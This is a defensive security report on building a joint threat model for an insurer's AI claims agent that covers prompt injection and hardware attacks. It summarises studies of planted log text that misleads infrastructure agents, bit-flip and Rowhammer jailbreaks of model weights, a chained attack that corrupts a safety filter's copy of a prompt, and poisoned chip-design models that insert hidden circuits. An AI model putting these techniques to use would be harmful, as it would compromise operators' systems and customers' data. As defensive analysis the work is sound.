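The insurer's exposure depends mainly on where the agent's programs run. If the insurer uses a public API, the programs probably run on its own application server, and the accelerators are in someone else's building. An attacker who escapes the container gets the insurer's passwords and customer records, but no access to the model's hardware. If the insurer owns its servers and runs everything on one machine to save money, the same escape gives the attacker a direct path to the accelerator and the BMC. Running the agent's programs on a cheap separate machine, with no accelerator and no connection to the management network, would break that path.

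Most fraudsters would have no reason to go on to compromise the baseboard management controller (BMC), because someone who controls the application server can already request payments. The BMC would mainly help them keep access after the insurer reinstalls the operating system, which is more useful to a spy or a ransomware gang.

*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems that combine several models and tools, describes an even more direct path. An injected prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug makes the machine access the same memory rows repeatedly, and the resulting Rowhammer bit flips change the model's weights. The survey presents this path as an illustration, not an experiment, and nobody has shown that a prompt can control memory precisely enough for Rowhammer without the attacker's own code already on the machine.

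### Agents that look after servers

The path is shorter if the agent's job is to run the infrastructure. Some companies now use agents to diagnose and repair failed services, a practice known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). The agent reads logs and performance figures, and it often has command-line access to the servers. Logs can contain text from outsiders, even though they look like the company's own data. For example, if a visitor to the insurer's website enters a username that doesn't exist, the error log may include it.

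In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues used this weakness to attack agents on three test applications. Their program sent faulty requests that left two things in the logs, a false explanation of the errors and a suggested repair. The errors set off an alert, and the agent found the explanation while investigating. The planted repairs would have installed software from the attacker's source, gone back to a version with a known flaw, or weakened a security setting.

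In 180 trials, the agents proposed the attacker's repair 90% of the time. The rate was 96% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, both now old models. Another model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. The 90% counts harmful proposals rather than compromised servers, but an agent that installs software from an attacker's source without asking anyone gives the attacker a way to run code.

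Ordinary prompt injections all failed in the same setting. The researchers tried ten standard ones, three times each, with the model's external safeguards off. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of these runs and mostly ignored it in the rest. The false explanations probably worked better because they contained no orders and offered an easy solution to the problem the agent was already trying to solve, much as Rehberger's attack on Claude Code presented a series of ordinary obstacles. The false explanations also got past three commercial and academic injection detectors.

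A human reviewer might not catch the attack either. The agents often added correct details that an outsider would not normally know, such as the exact version of the web server, so the false explanation read as if someone had examined the system carefully.

Before the agents read the logs, Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the parts that outsiders can write. It blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work, since diagnosing a fault seldom depends on what a visitor typed. This defence can't be used for the claims agent, whose job is to read what claimants write.

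A different approach is to accept that false text may mislead the agent, but check its actions. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage computer networks by placing hidden instructions or fake approvals in tickets, alerts and chat messages. The agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. Warnings and labels in the prompt reduced this to 18–26%, and a second model that reviewed each action reduced it to 10%.

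The researchers then added a check outside the model, which allowed a major change only if a separate approval record named the same device, change and time window. None of the 240 attacks got through, and the check still allowed every legitimate change. Blocking the tool for major changes was worse on both counts, because 5% of attacks still led to something unsafe and the block refused every approved change. Zero successes in 240 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.6%. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the 82.5% is a poor guide to current commercial agents. The result for the external check should carry over better because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

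The check depends on trustworthy approval records. If an administrator believes the agent's report and approves a repair the attacker wanted, the approval record will still be genuine. The administrator needs to see the original logs, with any text from outsiders marked.

Neither experiment included a BMC. But an agent that restarts failed servers or updates firmware might well hold BMC passwords, and a planted log entry could then lead to a firmware change without a container escape or Rowhammer. This last step is an inference, but it requires only that the agent use a tool it already has. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which each agent that sets up cloud systems has a verified identity and a short list of permitted actions. In tests, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure.

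### Agents that help design chips

A model can also affect hardware during design. Chip designers describe circuits in code, and they increasingly use language models to write and check that code. An attacker could hide an instruction in the documentation of a circuit block licensed from another company, and a model that reads it might then weaken the chip's security. *HarmChip* (2026), a set of tests for models used in chip design, explains that such a flaw would be worse than one in software because nobody can remove it from the silicon once the chip is made.

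Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, call prompt injection a fundamental risk for these systems but report no experiment in which it altered a chip design. The experiments they review test related attacks. In one, researchers put poisoned examples into the public code used to train a design model. When a request later contained a rare keyword, the model added a hidden malicious circuit to code that was still valid and could pass the usual functional tests. One defence reduced the attack's success rate to 33%. Another, which checks whether unusual wording in the request is changing the design, brought it close to zero.

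HarmChip tests jailbreaks using 120 threats across 16 areas of hardware design. Its attacker is a rogue designer or another user of the design tool, so it provides little evidence about instructions hidden in documents. In its tests, safety filters refused legitimate engineering work that contained suspicious words but let through harmful requests that looked like routine design changes.

Chip-design software is a weak point even without a language model. In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) examined how someone could alter a chip by compromising a library used by the design tools. They identified 717 possible attacks, rated 60 highly feasible, and carried out three on open-source tools. An agent that chooses and installs its own software packages could give an attacker a new way to deliver a compromised library. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of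 chip-design agents, also lists malicious scripts passed to design tools as a threat.

Agents are also starting to look for flaws in security chips and their firmware. *Mjolnir* (2026) presents agents that check the code of a root of trust, the component that a machine's other security checks rely on. Its threat model assumes that the code under review doesn't try to manipulate the agents, for example through comments. This assumption is reasonable for code from a cooperative supplier but would be dangerous when the buyer doesn't trust the supplier, which is when a check would be most valuable.

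An insurer can do almost nothing about this path and is unlikely to be its target, because a chip takes years to get from design to data centre and then goes to thousands of customers. Chip designers have much more reason to worry about it.

### From a memory fault to the next answer

A hardware attack can make a model misbehave while its output stays coherent. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) describes an experiment called PrisonBreak, in which Coalson and colleagues changed only 25 bits in a model's weights. The model then answered harmful requests that it would normally refuse, without any special wording in the prompts. The change lasts as long as the altered weights stay in memory.

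Making 25 chosen changes with Rowhammer alone would be hard, because it works only on cells that happen to be weak. GPUBreach suggests an easier method, because an attacker who has taken over the accelerator's page tables can set the weights to any values they choose. The two experiments used different models, and nobody seems to have publicly combined them, but there is no obvious obstacle to doing so.

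A fraudster would want the insurer's claims agent to obey instructions in attachments. This requires a different change to the weights from one that makes the agent explain how to make a weapon, which poses little risk to the insurer. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the first study of chosen bit changes in agents, found that its method consistently beat earlier ones against multi-stage agents. An attack that makes the claims agent more likely to obey instructions in attachments is therefore plausible.

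Attackers can also alter the model's record of the prompt instead of its weights. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) changed one bit in the cached calculations that serving software reuses for prompts with the same beginning. Every claim the insurer processes starts with the same system prompt, so a single fault could affect all of them until the software discards or recalculates the cached data.

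They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and made the changes in software at 30 random places in the cache. The table gives the results for one of the bits they changed, counting only answers that were correct before the fault.

| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
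| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

A changed answer is often still correct. A program can use different variable names and still work, although a different answer to a trivia question is usually wrong. Even without a fault, processing the multiple-choice questions in different batches made 1.5% of the answers wrong.

Yamamoto and Matsuura also sent 89 borderline medical requests to the model under a system prompt that prohibited medical advice. With 11 of the 30 faults, the model at least once refused as instructed but then made a medical claim. This happened in 12 of 2,670 responses, all to the same two requests, so the faults weakened the rule only slightly.

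Nearly all the harm fell on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without the fault. In the trivia test, 11% of the questions accounted for every harmful change. For the claims agent, the equivalent would be borderline claims, where a wrong decision looks like poor judgment rather than an attack, so monitoring the agent's decisions would be a weak way to detect the fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached data, for example with a checksum, which the serving software they tested doesn't do.

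A real attacker would have to hit the right block of memory on a shared accelerator, usually with error correction off. The GPUThor attack by Lin and colleagues shows that error correction can also fail, though rarely. The attacker also can't choose which claims go wrong, so this method is more useful for sabotage than for fraud.

Software flaws can have the same effect with much less effort. In August 2026 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program that runs models locally, and persistently change a model's behaviour. An insurer investigating strange answers should check who can reach the model server over the network before suspecting the memory chips.

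### Cascade

The closest published work to a complete combined attack is *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, March 2026), the successor to a 2024 survey by many of the same researchers. *Cascade* presents a method for finding attack paths through systems with several models, databases and tools. The method draws on a collection that includes 100 papers about attacks on models, 100 published software flaws, and hardware attacks. A language model selects attacks that fit the attacker's goal and abilities, tries them on a test system, and changes the combination until one works or time runs out.

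Cascade divides attackers into three classes:

| Attacker | Starting position | Equivalent for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Can send requests or add files | A claimant |
| Privileged | Controls part of the system, such as a database, the tools or the scheduling of jobs | A contractor with an administrator's account |
| Hardware | Can exploit memory faults or side channels, and in some cases attach devices | Another customer on the same machine, or a technician |

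An attacker can move between classes. A claimant might use a crafted request and a software flaw to gain an administrator's powers. With those powers, the claimant could carry out a side-channel attack using precise timers or performance counters, which ordinary users often can't access. A threat model that covers only the claimant's initial access will miss attacks that become possible after the first one succeeds.

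However, the hardware class is too broad. The 2024 survey separated people who can only run programs on the hardware from people who can touch it. An insurer should keep that distinction, because getting into a guarded data centre is much harder than renting space on a shared accelerator, which anyone with a credit card can do.

The main case study is an attack on a chat system with three parts. One program rewrites each user's prompt, a filter decides whether it is safe, and the main model answers it. To make the main model answer a harmful request, the attacker crashes the rewriting program, uses a memory fault to change the filter's copy of the prompt so that it looks harmless, and sends the main model a jailbreak. The fault doesn't affect the main model's own copy of the prompt.

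Banerjee and colleagues tested the filter step on 50 harmful prompts. They then combined the steps by multiplying their success rates:

0.973 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.654

The 0.973 is the chance of producing the memory fault. The next number is the share of prompts that got past the filter after the fault, and the last is the share for which the researchers found a working jailbreak. The result is an estimated success rate of about 65% for the attack. Two other ways of placing the fault gave 57% and 75%, with the higher rate coming from the least precise method.

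The researchers measured two of those three numbers themselves and borrowed the third, 0.973, from Phoenix, a Rowhammer study of DDR5, the memory in ordinary computers. A filter of this kind would normally run on an accelerator with different memory. Using another borrowed figure, 0.993, instead would raise the result to 0.667, but neither borrowed figure was measured on the system in the case study.

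Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent, but prompts that easily fool the filter may be easier or harder to turn into a jailbreak. If both steps used the same 50 prompts, 41 passed each step, so between 32 and 41 passed both. Allowing for the memory fault, the combined rate would be between 0.62 and 0.80, so assuming independence makes a fairly small difference here.

The steps missing from the calculation matter more, because it assumes the attacker is certain to crash the rewriting program and to get a program onto the same physical machine as the filter. If the attacker had only a one in ten chance of landing on that machine, the result would fall from 0.654 to about 0.065. The case study also assumes that the attacker knows how the system is built. Because its attacker can run programs on the victim's machine from the beginning, it doesn't demonstrate the progression from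 claimant to hardware attacker that the three classes describe.

The models were small and open. The main model was a version of Llama with one billion parameters, and the filter had eight billion. Finding each jailbreak took an average of about two hours on four accelerators and required access to a model's weights. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such jailbreaks can transfer to private models, but didn't test this. The 65% figure is best read as evidence that the parts of the attack can work together, not as the chance of success against a commercial service.

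The design weakness behind the attack doesn't depend on model size. The rewriting program was optional, so when it crashed, prompts went ahead without it. The claims agent could have the same problem if its injection detector fails during a busy morning and the software sends emails to the model unchecked. Holding those claims for an employee would delay them, but it would remove the attacker's reason to crash the detector.

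Rowhammer is only one possible cause of the memory fault. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an ordinary software memory bug or a malicious network device could also change the filter's copy of the prompt. Error correction is still worth having, but it wouldn't close this attack path.

They also describe shorter combinations. In one demonstration, they added a malicious software package to a model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and the package sent users' queries to an attacker. In another combination, which they did not test, someone with a device attached to the machine reads the model's confidence scores to work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

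### Components that several paths share

These paths start in different places but pass through some of the same components. A weakness in a shared component can help several attackers, so defending that component can block several attacks.

| Component | How attackers could use it | What would get in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that runs the agent's programs | Escape from a container, or attack a neighbour's memory | A separate machine without accelerators or management access |
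| Sources of software packages | Get an infrastructure agent, a chip-design tool or a shared model to load malicious code | A list of approved sources that agents can't change |
| BMC | Keep control after a reinstall, or change the model in memory | An isolated network, and approval outside the model for each change |
| Serving software's memory | Change the cached system prompt or the filter's copy of an email | Checksums, error correction and no sharing with other customers |
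| Logs | Mislead an infrastructure agent, or the people investigating a strange payment | Labels on outsiders' text, and copies on another system |

Software packages are easy to overlook because they belong to neither the prompt nor the hardware. The compromised chip-design libraries, the malicious package on Hugging Face and one of the three kinds of false repair that Pasquini and colleagues planted all depend on a person or an agent installing code from the wrong place.

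A fraudster's attack path also has to end at the payment system, where the £200 cap applies whether a hidden instruction, a planted log entry or a changed bit produced the request. Running the payment system on a separate computer protects it from an attack on the agent's server, but not if both machines have the same BMC password or the same infrastructure agent manages them. An attacker could then raise the cap without emailing the claims agent.

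## How to build one threat model for both

Two separate threat models could both miss the risk of a BMC password shared by the agent's server and the payment computer. The application team's diagram ends at the payment request, and the infrastructure team might find the reused password but not know that it protects money.

The teams build a joint threat model in seven steps: they state the harms to prevent, list the components and suppliers, draw the data flows, mark the trust boundaries, assign attackers, write attack paths, and name an owner for each control. The example here is the version of the claims agent that runs on rented accelerators shared with other customers, because it involves the most parties. The insurer loads an open model onto these accelerators and runs the payment system on a separate computer that it owns.

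### A review to build on

The insurer can take most of its layers, boundaries and attackers from the November 2026 review by Zhou and colleagues. They searched for research up to June 2026 and found 1,487 different records. After screening these and following up references, they kept 120 studies, of which 52 present attacks, 50 present defences, and 18 are measurements or benchmarks. One researcher classified every study, and a second independently classified 30 of them. Agreement between the two ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the question, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

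The review found that 53 studies (44.2%) concern behavioural integrity, meaning that the model follows its provider's policy and puts the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. Jailbreaks and prompt injection violate it. Only 16 studies (13.3%) examine whether customers get the model they pay for, whether the service stays available at a bounded cost, or whether anyone can trace an output afterwards. The real imbalance may be greater, because the researchers took only a representative sample of the work on behaviour but tried to find everything on the neglected subjects.

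Only seven of the 120 studies cover more than one layer of a service, and none tests how protections in different layers work together. The insurer, for example, will have to work out whether confidential computing still keeps prompts private in its own system when customers share a cache.

### The harms to prevent

The insurer should describe the harms in words that a claims manager would use, with a limit for each. The limits here are invented:

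- More than £2,000 a day goes to people who aren't owed it.
- An outsider obtains any customer's records.
- The agent decides claims unfairly for more than a week before anyone notices.
- Customers with urgent claims wait more than three days for payment.

Without limits, the teams can't tell whether a control is good enough. The first limit also gives the payments team a figure for the daily cap.

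A list of harms applies to both text and hardware, since either could cause any of the four harms. It also includes attacks that a conventional assessment might ignore. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, note that intruders have traditionally wanted to gain privileges and move through a network. Someone attacking an AI system may only want to slow it down, make it less accurate or swamp its users with false alarms.

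Zhou and colleagues define six security goals that the insurer can use to check its list. One that it would probably overlook is service integrity, which has two conditions for every request *x*:

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*  and  *c*(*S*, *x*) = *π*(*τ*(*x*))

*S*(*x*) is the probability distribution of the service's outputs, and *M*\*(*x*) is the distribution for the model in the contract. *D* measures the difference between them, and *ε* allows for harmless variation between chips and batches. The bill, *c*, must equal the published price, *π*, of the tokens the service actually used, *τ*. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model breaks the first condition, and one that overcounts tokens breaks the second.

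The definition doesn't depend on the cause. If an intruder alters the weights in memory, the service can break the first condition even if the provider is honest. The insurer can therefore treat a dishonest reseller and a tampered server as two causes of the same harm.

The review cites a mid-2024 audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models gave a different range of outputs from the original weights. That doesn't prove anyone meant to cheat, because compressing a model to save memory can have the same effect.

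### Components, suppliers and data flows

The first five layers in this table come from Zhou and colleagues.

| Layer | Parts of the claims agent | Who supplies or runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply | The open model's weights, and a compressed copy that fits the rented card | Model publisher, model-sharing site, insurer |
| Serving | Software that queues requests and caches the system prompt | Open-source developers, insurer |
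| Interface | Logins, rate limits, usage records | Insurer |
| Context assembly | System prompt, email, PDF text, customer record | Insurer, claimant, plumber |
| Output | Replies, record searches, payment requests | Insurer |
| Hardware and data centre (added here) | Accelerator, server, BMC, firmware, building | Chip designer, server maker, firmware company, cloud company |

For each part, the insurer records who can change it and when support ends. A hardware bill of materials can fill in much of the last row if the cloud company will share one. For software, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, covers parts that are easy to forget, such as input filters and the database that selects documents for the model to read.

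The compressed copy of the model needs its own entry in the threat model. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which this step triggered malicious behaviour. A model could therefore pass its tests at full size but misbehave once compressed to fit the insurer's smaller card. The insurer should test both the copy it downloaded and the compressed copy that will process claims.

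The application team then draws the route of a claim from the email to the payment. The infrastructure team draws four flows that application diagrams often omit:

- weights moving from the publisher to the accelerator's memory
- firmware updates moving from manufacturers to devices
- administrators' commands going to the BMC
- logs going to the people and agents who read them

Beside each arrow, the teams write who can put data there, what checks it, and where it is unencrypted. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that models generally need unencrypted data to work, so a claimant's bank details will be readable somewhere on the route, and the diagram should show where.

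The teams can keep two diagrams if they use the same names for the machines that appear in both. If a server is labelled "claims-prod" in one diagram and "GPU node 7" in the other, readers are unlikely to notice that it is the same machine.

### Six trust boundaries

Zhou and colleagues identify five trust boundaries and describe six classes of attacker. The table uses shorter names for the boundaries and adds a hardware boundary.

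| Boundary | What it separates | Who might cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The service and the people who call it | An employee attempting a jailbreak, or a customer who can train the model further |
| Neighbour | Customers who share machines | Another customer who times responses, or an eavesdropper on the network |
| Context | The developers' instructions, the user's requests and outside material | A claimant who hides an instruction in an estimate |
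| Provider | The customer and whoever runs the model for it | A provider or reseller that reads prompts or substitutes models |
| Model and software supply | The service and its sources of data, weights and code | Someone who publishes a malicious model |
| Hardware (added here) | The service and the companies that make or house its machines | A firmware supplier, a data-centre technician, or an intruder on the management network |

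This report adds the hardware boundary. The review's supply boundary covers training data, saved models, add-on weights and software libraries, but not chips. The review also excludes general hardware security unless it affects model serving.

Chips have their own hardware boundary, separate from the existing supply boundary, because they need different controls from weights files. The insurer can check the signature on a weights file, test the file and keep a clean copy. It can't do this with a chip, and other companies keep changing the firmware long after delivery. Deliveries also cross the hardware boundary, so the threat model can include shortages.

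The provider boundary doesn't cover the problem either. An honest cloud company can still run a BMC with a flaw that its supplier hasn't fixed. The insurer will miss this if it asks only whether it trusts the cloud company.

The hardware boundary covers very different people, from chip makers to server-room technicians. If the insurer buys its own machines, it should split the boundary in two, because it deals with the makers directly and runs the server room itself. If it rents them, one boundary is enough, because it deals with both groups through a single contract.

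In the review, the neighbour only observes response times or encrypted traffic. Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer attacks to show that a neighbour on some accelerators can also change memory and take over the server, so the insurer's model should include both kinds of attack.

The insurer cannot rely on checks at the context boundary or the hardware boundary, so it has to enforce its limits elsewhere, such as on the payment computer.

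The boundaries move if the insurer changes how it runs the model. If it uses a public API, the provider boundary covers the whole model service. If it runs the model on its own servers, the neighbour boundary disappears unless other departments run programs there.

### Protections a customer can adopt alone

The review also records who can deploy each of the 50 defences. Customers can deploy 20 of them on their own, using an unmodified API. These include filters, rules for tool calls, and designs such as CaMeL that keep outside text away from decisions. The provider has to implement the other 30.

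Customers have fewer options if the provider itself is the threat. On their own, they can adopt only 6 of the 20 defences against a provider, and none of the 10 that rely on cryptography or hardware. Even with the provider's cooperation, some of those 10 are far too slow. Eight of them let the provider run a model without seeing the customer's input, but researchers have tried only two of the eight on models with at least seven billion weights. One needed about five minutes per token, so a 100-token reply would take more than eight hours.

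Five of the six available defences disguise sensitive parts of a prompt or keep them on the customer's own computer. An insurer that uses a public API could replace names and account numbers with placeholders, then restore the originals in the reply. This hides the identifiers better than it hides the rest of the prompt, since a description of an unusual house may still identify its owner.

The sixth is a statistical test that compares the service's answers with those from the original weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various alterations. The insurer can't get a closed model's original weights, so it could only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones. That would reveal a change but not a model that was wrong from the start. The test also can't check the bill.

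An insurer that rents accelerators can use confidential computing if the cloud company supports it. In one benchmark in the review, it slowed most requests on NVIDIA's H100 by less than 7%, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The evidence for many defences is weak. Researchers tested 30% of the defences on a commercial service, compared with 64.3% of the attacks and measurements. They fully tested 5 of the 20 defences for behavioural integrity against attackers who could adapt. The review found no study of a defence against supply-chain attackers, although ordinary software security offers some defences, such as signed files.

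### What published frameworks cover

Before writing attack paths, the teams can check their lists for gaps against published frameworks, which cover prompt attacks much more thoroughly than hardware.

MITRE ATLAS (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI, has separate entries for direct injection, indirect injection, and injections triggered by a particular event. Other entries describe how attackers use an agent's tools to act or to send data out. ATLAS covers the hardware supply chain in two sentences, noting that attackers may disrupt or manipulate it and that models often run on specialised chips. "Disrupt" covers stopped deliveries, but ATLAS doesn't explain how an attack on the hardware supply chain would work.

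ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. In MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked on a realistic system, and "Realized" that attackers have used it. Prompt injection as a whole is rated Realized, though its indirect form is rated Demonstrated. Hardware attacks are rated Feasible, the lowest rating among the six kinds of AI supply-chain attack.

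That rating is fair for attacks aimed at AI, but it doesn't mean the servers are safe. Attackers have already exploited AMI's BMC flaw, and an AI server with the same firmware is just as vulnerable. MITRE's general catalogue, ATT&CK, is more useful for hardware. Its *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) describes tampering with hardware or firmware before delivery and recommends checking startup integrity. MITRE also maintains a catalogue of defences, D3FEND, but *Hardware*, its page for the ATLAS technique, still contains only the definition and a request for contributions.

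The best-known list of risks for language-model applications comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents for its latest edition. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* lists all ten, with prompt injection first, excessive agency third and supply-chain risks fourth. None of the ten categories is specifically about hardware.

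Excessive agency means giving an AI system more power than it needs. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which supports the OWASP project, says in OWASP's announcement that the experts' judgment and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners rank prompt injection first, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Attackers may seldom use it, or investigators may mistake its effects for ordinary model errors. Strictly limiting what the agent can do helps in either case.

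NIST's guidance is spread over several documents. Its catalogue of attacks covers direct and indirect prompt injection but has little on the hardware supply chain. Zhou and colleagues say NIST's Generative AI Profile, a risk management guide, covers third-party components but doesn't list the abuse of computing resources. For hardware, an insurer would need NIST's practice guide on checking computers when they arrive.

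The Coalition for Secure AI's paper comes closest to covering both hardware supply and prompt attacks. It recommends attestation, secure boot and protection against tampering in transit, and it describes who is responsible for what when a company owns its servers, rents them or buys a managed service. But neither of its two tables of infrastructure threats has a row for chips or firmware. Its advice on indirect prompt injection relies on filters and on controlling access to outside data, which is little help to an insurer that has to accept email from anyone. It gives better advice on tools, suggesting that they be read-only where possible and that the model get the fewest permissions it needs.

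| Framework | Prompts | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Detailed entries for injection, jailbreaks and misuse of tools | One entry of two sentences |
| OWASP 2026 list | Prompt injection is the top risk | No category of its own |
| NIST guidance | Definitions of direct and indirect attacks | A practice guide separate from the AI documents |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Indirect injection and unsafe tool calls | Brief advice on attestation, secure boot and transit |

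Government guidance has begun to include hardware. According to *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, a glossary entry by the security company PurpleSec, US and allied agencies issued joint guidance in March 2026 that names hardware as one of six parts of the AI supply chain. An earlier guide from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) refers readers to NIST's catalogue and ATLAS for classifying risks, but those sources contain much less about chips than about models.

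Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, and none requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request or how many tokens the request used. Customers need this check, so the insurer would have to negotiate it in its contract.

### Writing the attack paths

The teams should trace paths forward from each attacker, asking what that person can reach next, and backward from each harm, asking what must happen just before it. For example, a wrongful payment requires the payment computer to accept a request, which could come from the agent or from someone using the agent's credentials. An attacker could also change the cap first. To find out who could change it, the teams have to check the computer's administrators, its BMC and any agent that manages it. A forward search from a claimant's email could easily miss all three.

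The steps in a path should depend on one another. Zhou and colleagues illustrate combined attacks with an application that has four problems. An instruction on a web page enters the context, the agent sends the context to the attacker, a neighbour works out the system prompt from response times, and a reseller substitutes a cheaper model. Only the first two form a path. The neighbour and the reseller could succeed without them, so blocking the instruction would leave both of those problems in place. The insurer should give each of these two problems its own row.

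An attack path can end when it causes one of the listed harms, so a fraudster's path will usually stop before the firmware, while a spy's may reach it.

The finished model for the claims agent has eight paths:

| Path | Boundaries crossed | Harm | Control that breaks the path | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A claimant hides an instruction in an estimate, and the agent requests a payment | Context | Wrongful payment | Payment cap, daily total and verified accounts, on the payment computer | Head of payments |
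| 2. A claimant's instruction makes the agent look up other customers and put their details in its reply | Context | Leaked records | Searches return only the policy on the current claim | Lead agent developer |
| 3. A claimant hides a long puzzle in an attachment, and the model uses up its capacity on it | Context | Late payments | Limit on tokens and time per claim | Lead agent developer |
| 4. Another customer changes bits in shared memory, takes over the server and reads records | Neighbour | Leaked records | An accelerator and server that no other customer uses | Infrastructure manager |
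| 5. An intruder gets into the BMC and alters the weights, so the agent favours one repair firm | Hardware | Unfair decisions | An isolated management network, with regular comparison of decisions on another machine | Infrastructure manager |
| 6. Someone publishes a malicious model file, which runs code when the insurer loads it and steals the agent's credentials | Model and software supply | Wrongful payment, leaked records | Signed files from approved sources, in a format that can't run code | Lead agent developer |
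| 7. An outsider plants false text in a log, and an infrastructure agent uses the BMC to change the payment computer | Context, hardware | Wrongful payment | Approval outside the model for every change | Infrastructure manager |
| 8. A shortage, an export rule or a supplier's failure takes away the accelerators | Hardware | Late payments | A smaller model on ordinary processors, and trained staff | Claims manager |

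The evidence for these paths varies. EchoLeak and the Grok leak resembled path 2. For path 3, the review cites an experiment in which planted puzzles slowed reasoning models by a factor of up to 46 without changing their answers, so checking the answers wouldn't reveal the attack. Path 4 depends on the type of card and its settings. Eclypsium has demonstrated the change to the weights in path 5, but nobody has reported criminals doing this.

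Path 6 is well supported. One scan in the review found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face. Smith and Ingram describe a related attack from late 2022, in which someone uploaded a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, an AI library, and stole data from computers that installed it. They also warn that Keras, another AI library, can load older models through vulnerable code to stay compatible with them. Updating the library is not enough, so the insurer should refuse unsafe formats.

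Nobody has demonstrated path 7 from start to finish. It still belongs in the table because it could remove the payment cap, which also limits the losses from paths 1 and 6. Path 8 needs no attacker, which is one reason to begin with harms.

The insurer has also deliberately left some paths out. A foundry employee could add a backdoor to a chip, and a technician could attach a device to a server's memory. The insurer accepts these risks because it is an unlikely target and has no affordable way to inspect the machines. It records the decision, the reason for it, and what would change it, such as moving to a small hosting company with poor physical security. Otherwise, someone reading the table next year won't know whether the teams considered these risks or forgot them.

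The table has no scores yet. Putting prompt and hardware attacks on one numerical scale takes a separate method.

### Naming an owner for each control

Each control needs one owner who has the authority to change it and a way to show that it works. The head of payments can send a request for £201 with the agent's real credentials and check that the payment computer refuses it. The lead developer can ask the agent for another customer's policy and confirm that the search returns nothing. Both tests take minutes and don't depend on the model's behaviour.

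Controls at a supplier are harder to assign. The infrastructure manager can't inspect the cloud company's management network, but can choose the rental terms and ask for evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends asking for attestation, vulnerability scans, access logs and independent security assessments. A small insurer may receive only a standard audit report. If that report doesn't cover BMCs, the insurer should mark the isolation in path 5 as unverified in the table and rely more on comparing decisions with those from a separate machine.

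Path 8 shows why the owner shouldn't always be a technical specialist. Procurement can find another supplier, but the claims manager knows how many people it takes to process urgent claims by hand and can train them. A practice day without the agent would show whether the three-day limit is realistic.

The teams should review the table whenever the agent gets a new tool, the model or accelerator changes, or a device nears the end of its firmware support. They should also schedule regular reviews, because the Coalition for Secure AI warns that a provider may change its serving infrastructure without telling customers. At each review, the application team explains the hardware paths and the infrastructure team explains the prompt paths. If either team can't explain how a path reaches the payment computer, the description probably needs more detail.

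## How to score prompt and hardware attacks on one scale

The insurer's eight attack paths have owners and controls but no ranking. Few people can judge from experience whether a hidden instruction in an email is more dangerous than a flaw in a baseboard management controller (BMC). *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) provides the closest published method for comparing them. An analyst scores how easy each step of an attack is, combines the scores along each path, and adds the harm once at the end. The results are useful for comparing defences but provide little information about financial losses, so the insurer also needs to estimate its losses in pounds.

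### Trees, steps and the formula

The analyst draws an attack-defence tree for each harm, with the harm at the top and the attacker's steps below it. Defences go beside the steps they would hinder. The attacker may need only one of a set of steps, or all of them, sometimes in a fixed order. Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each path into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step that uses it.

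Each step gets an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula:

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The weights come from FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*. FIRST is the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS.

| Factor | What the analyst asks | Weights |
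|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (*AV*) | How close must the attacker get? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (*AC*) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
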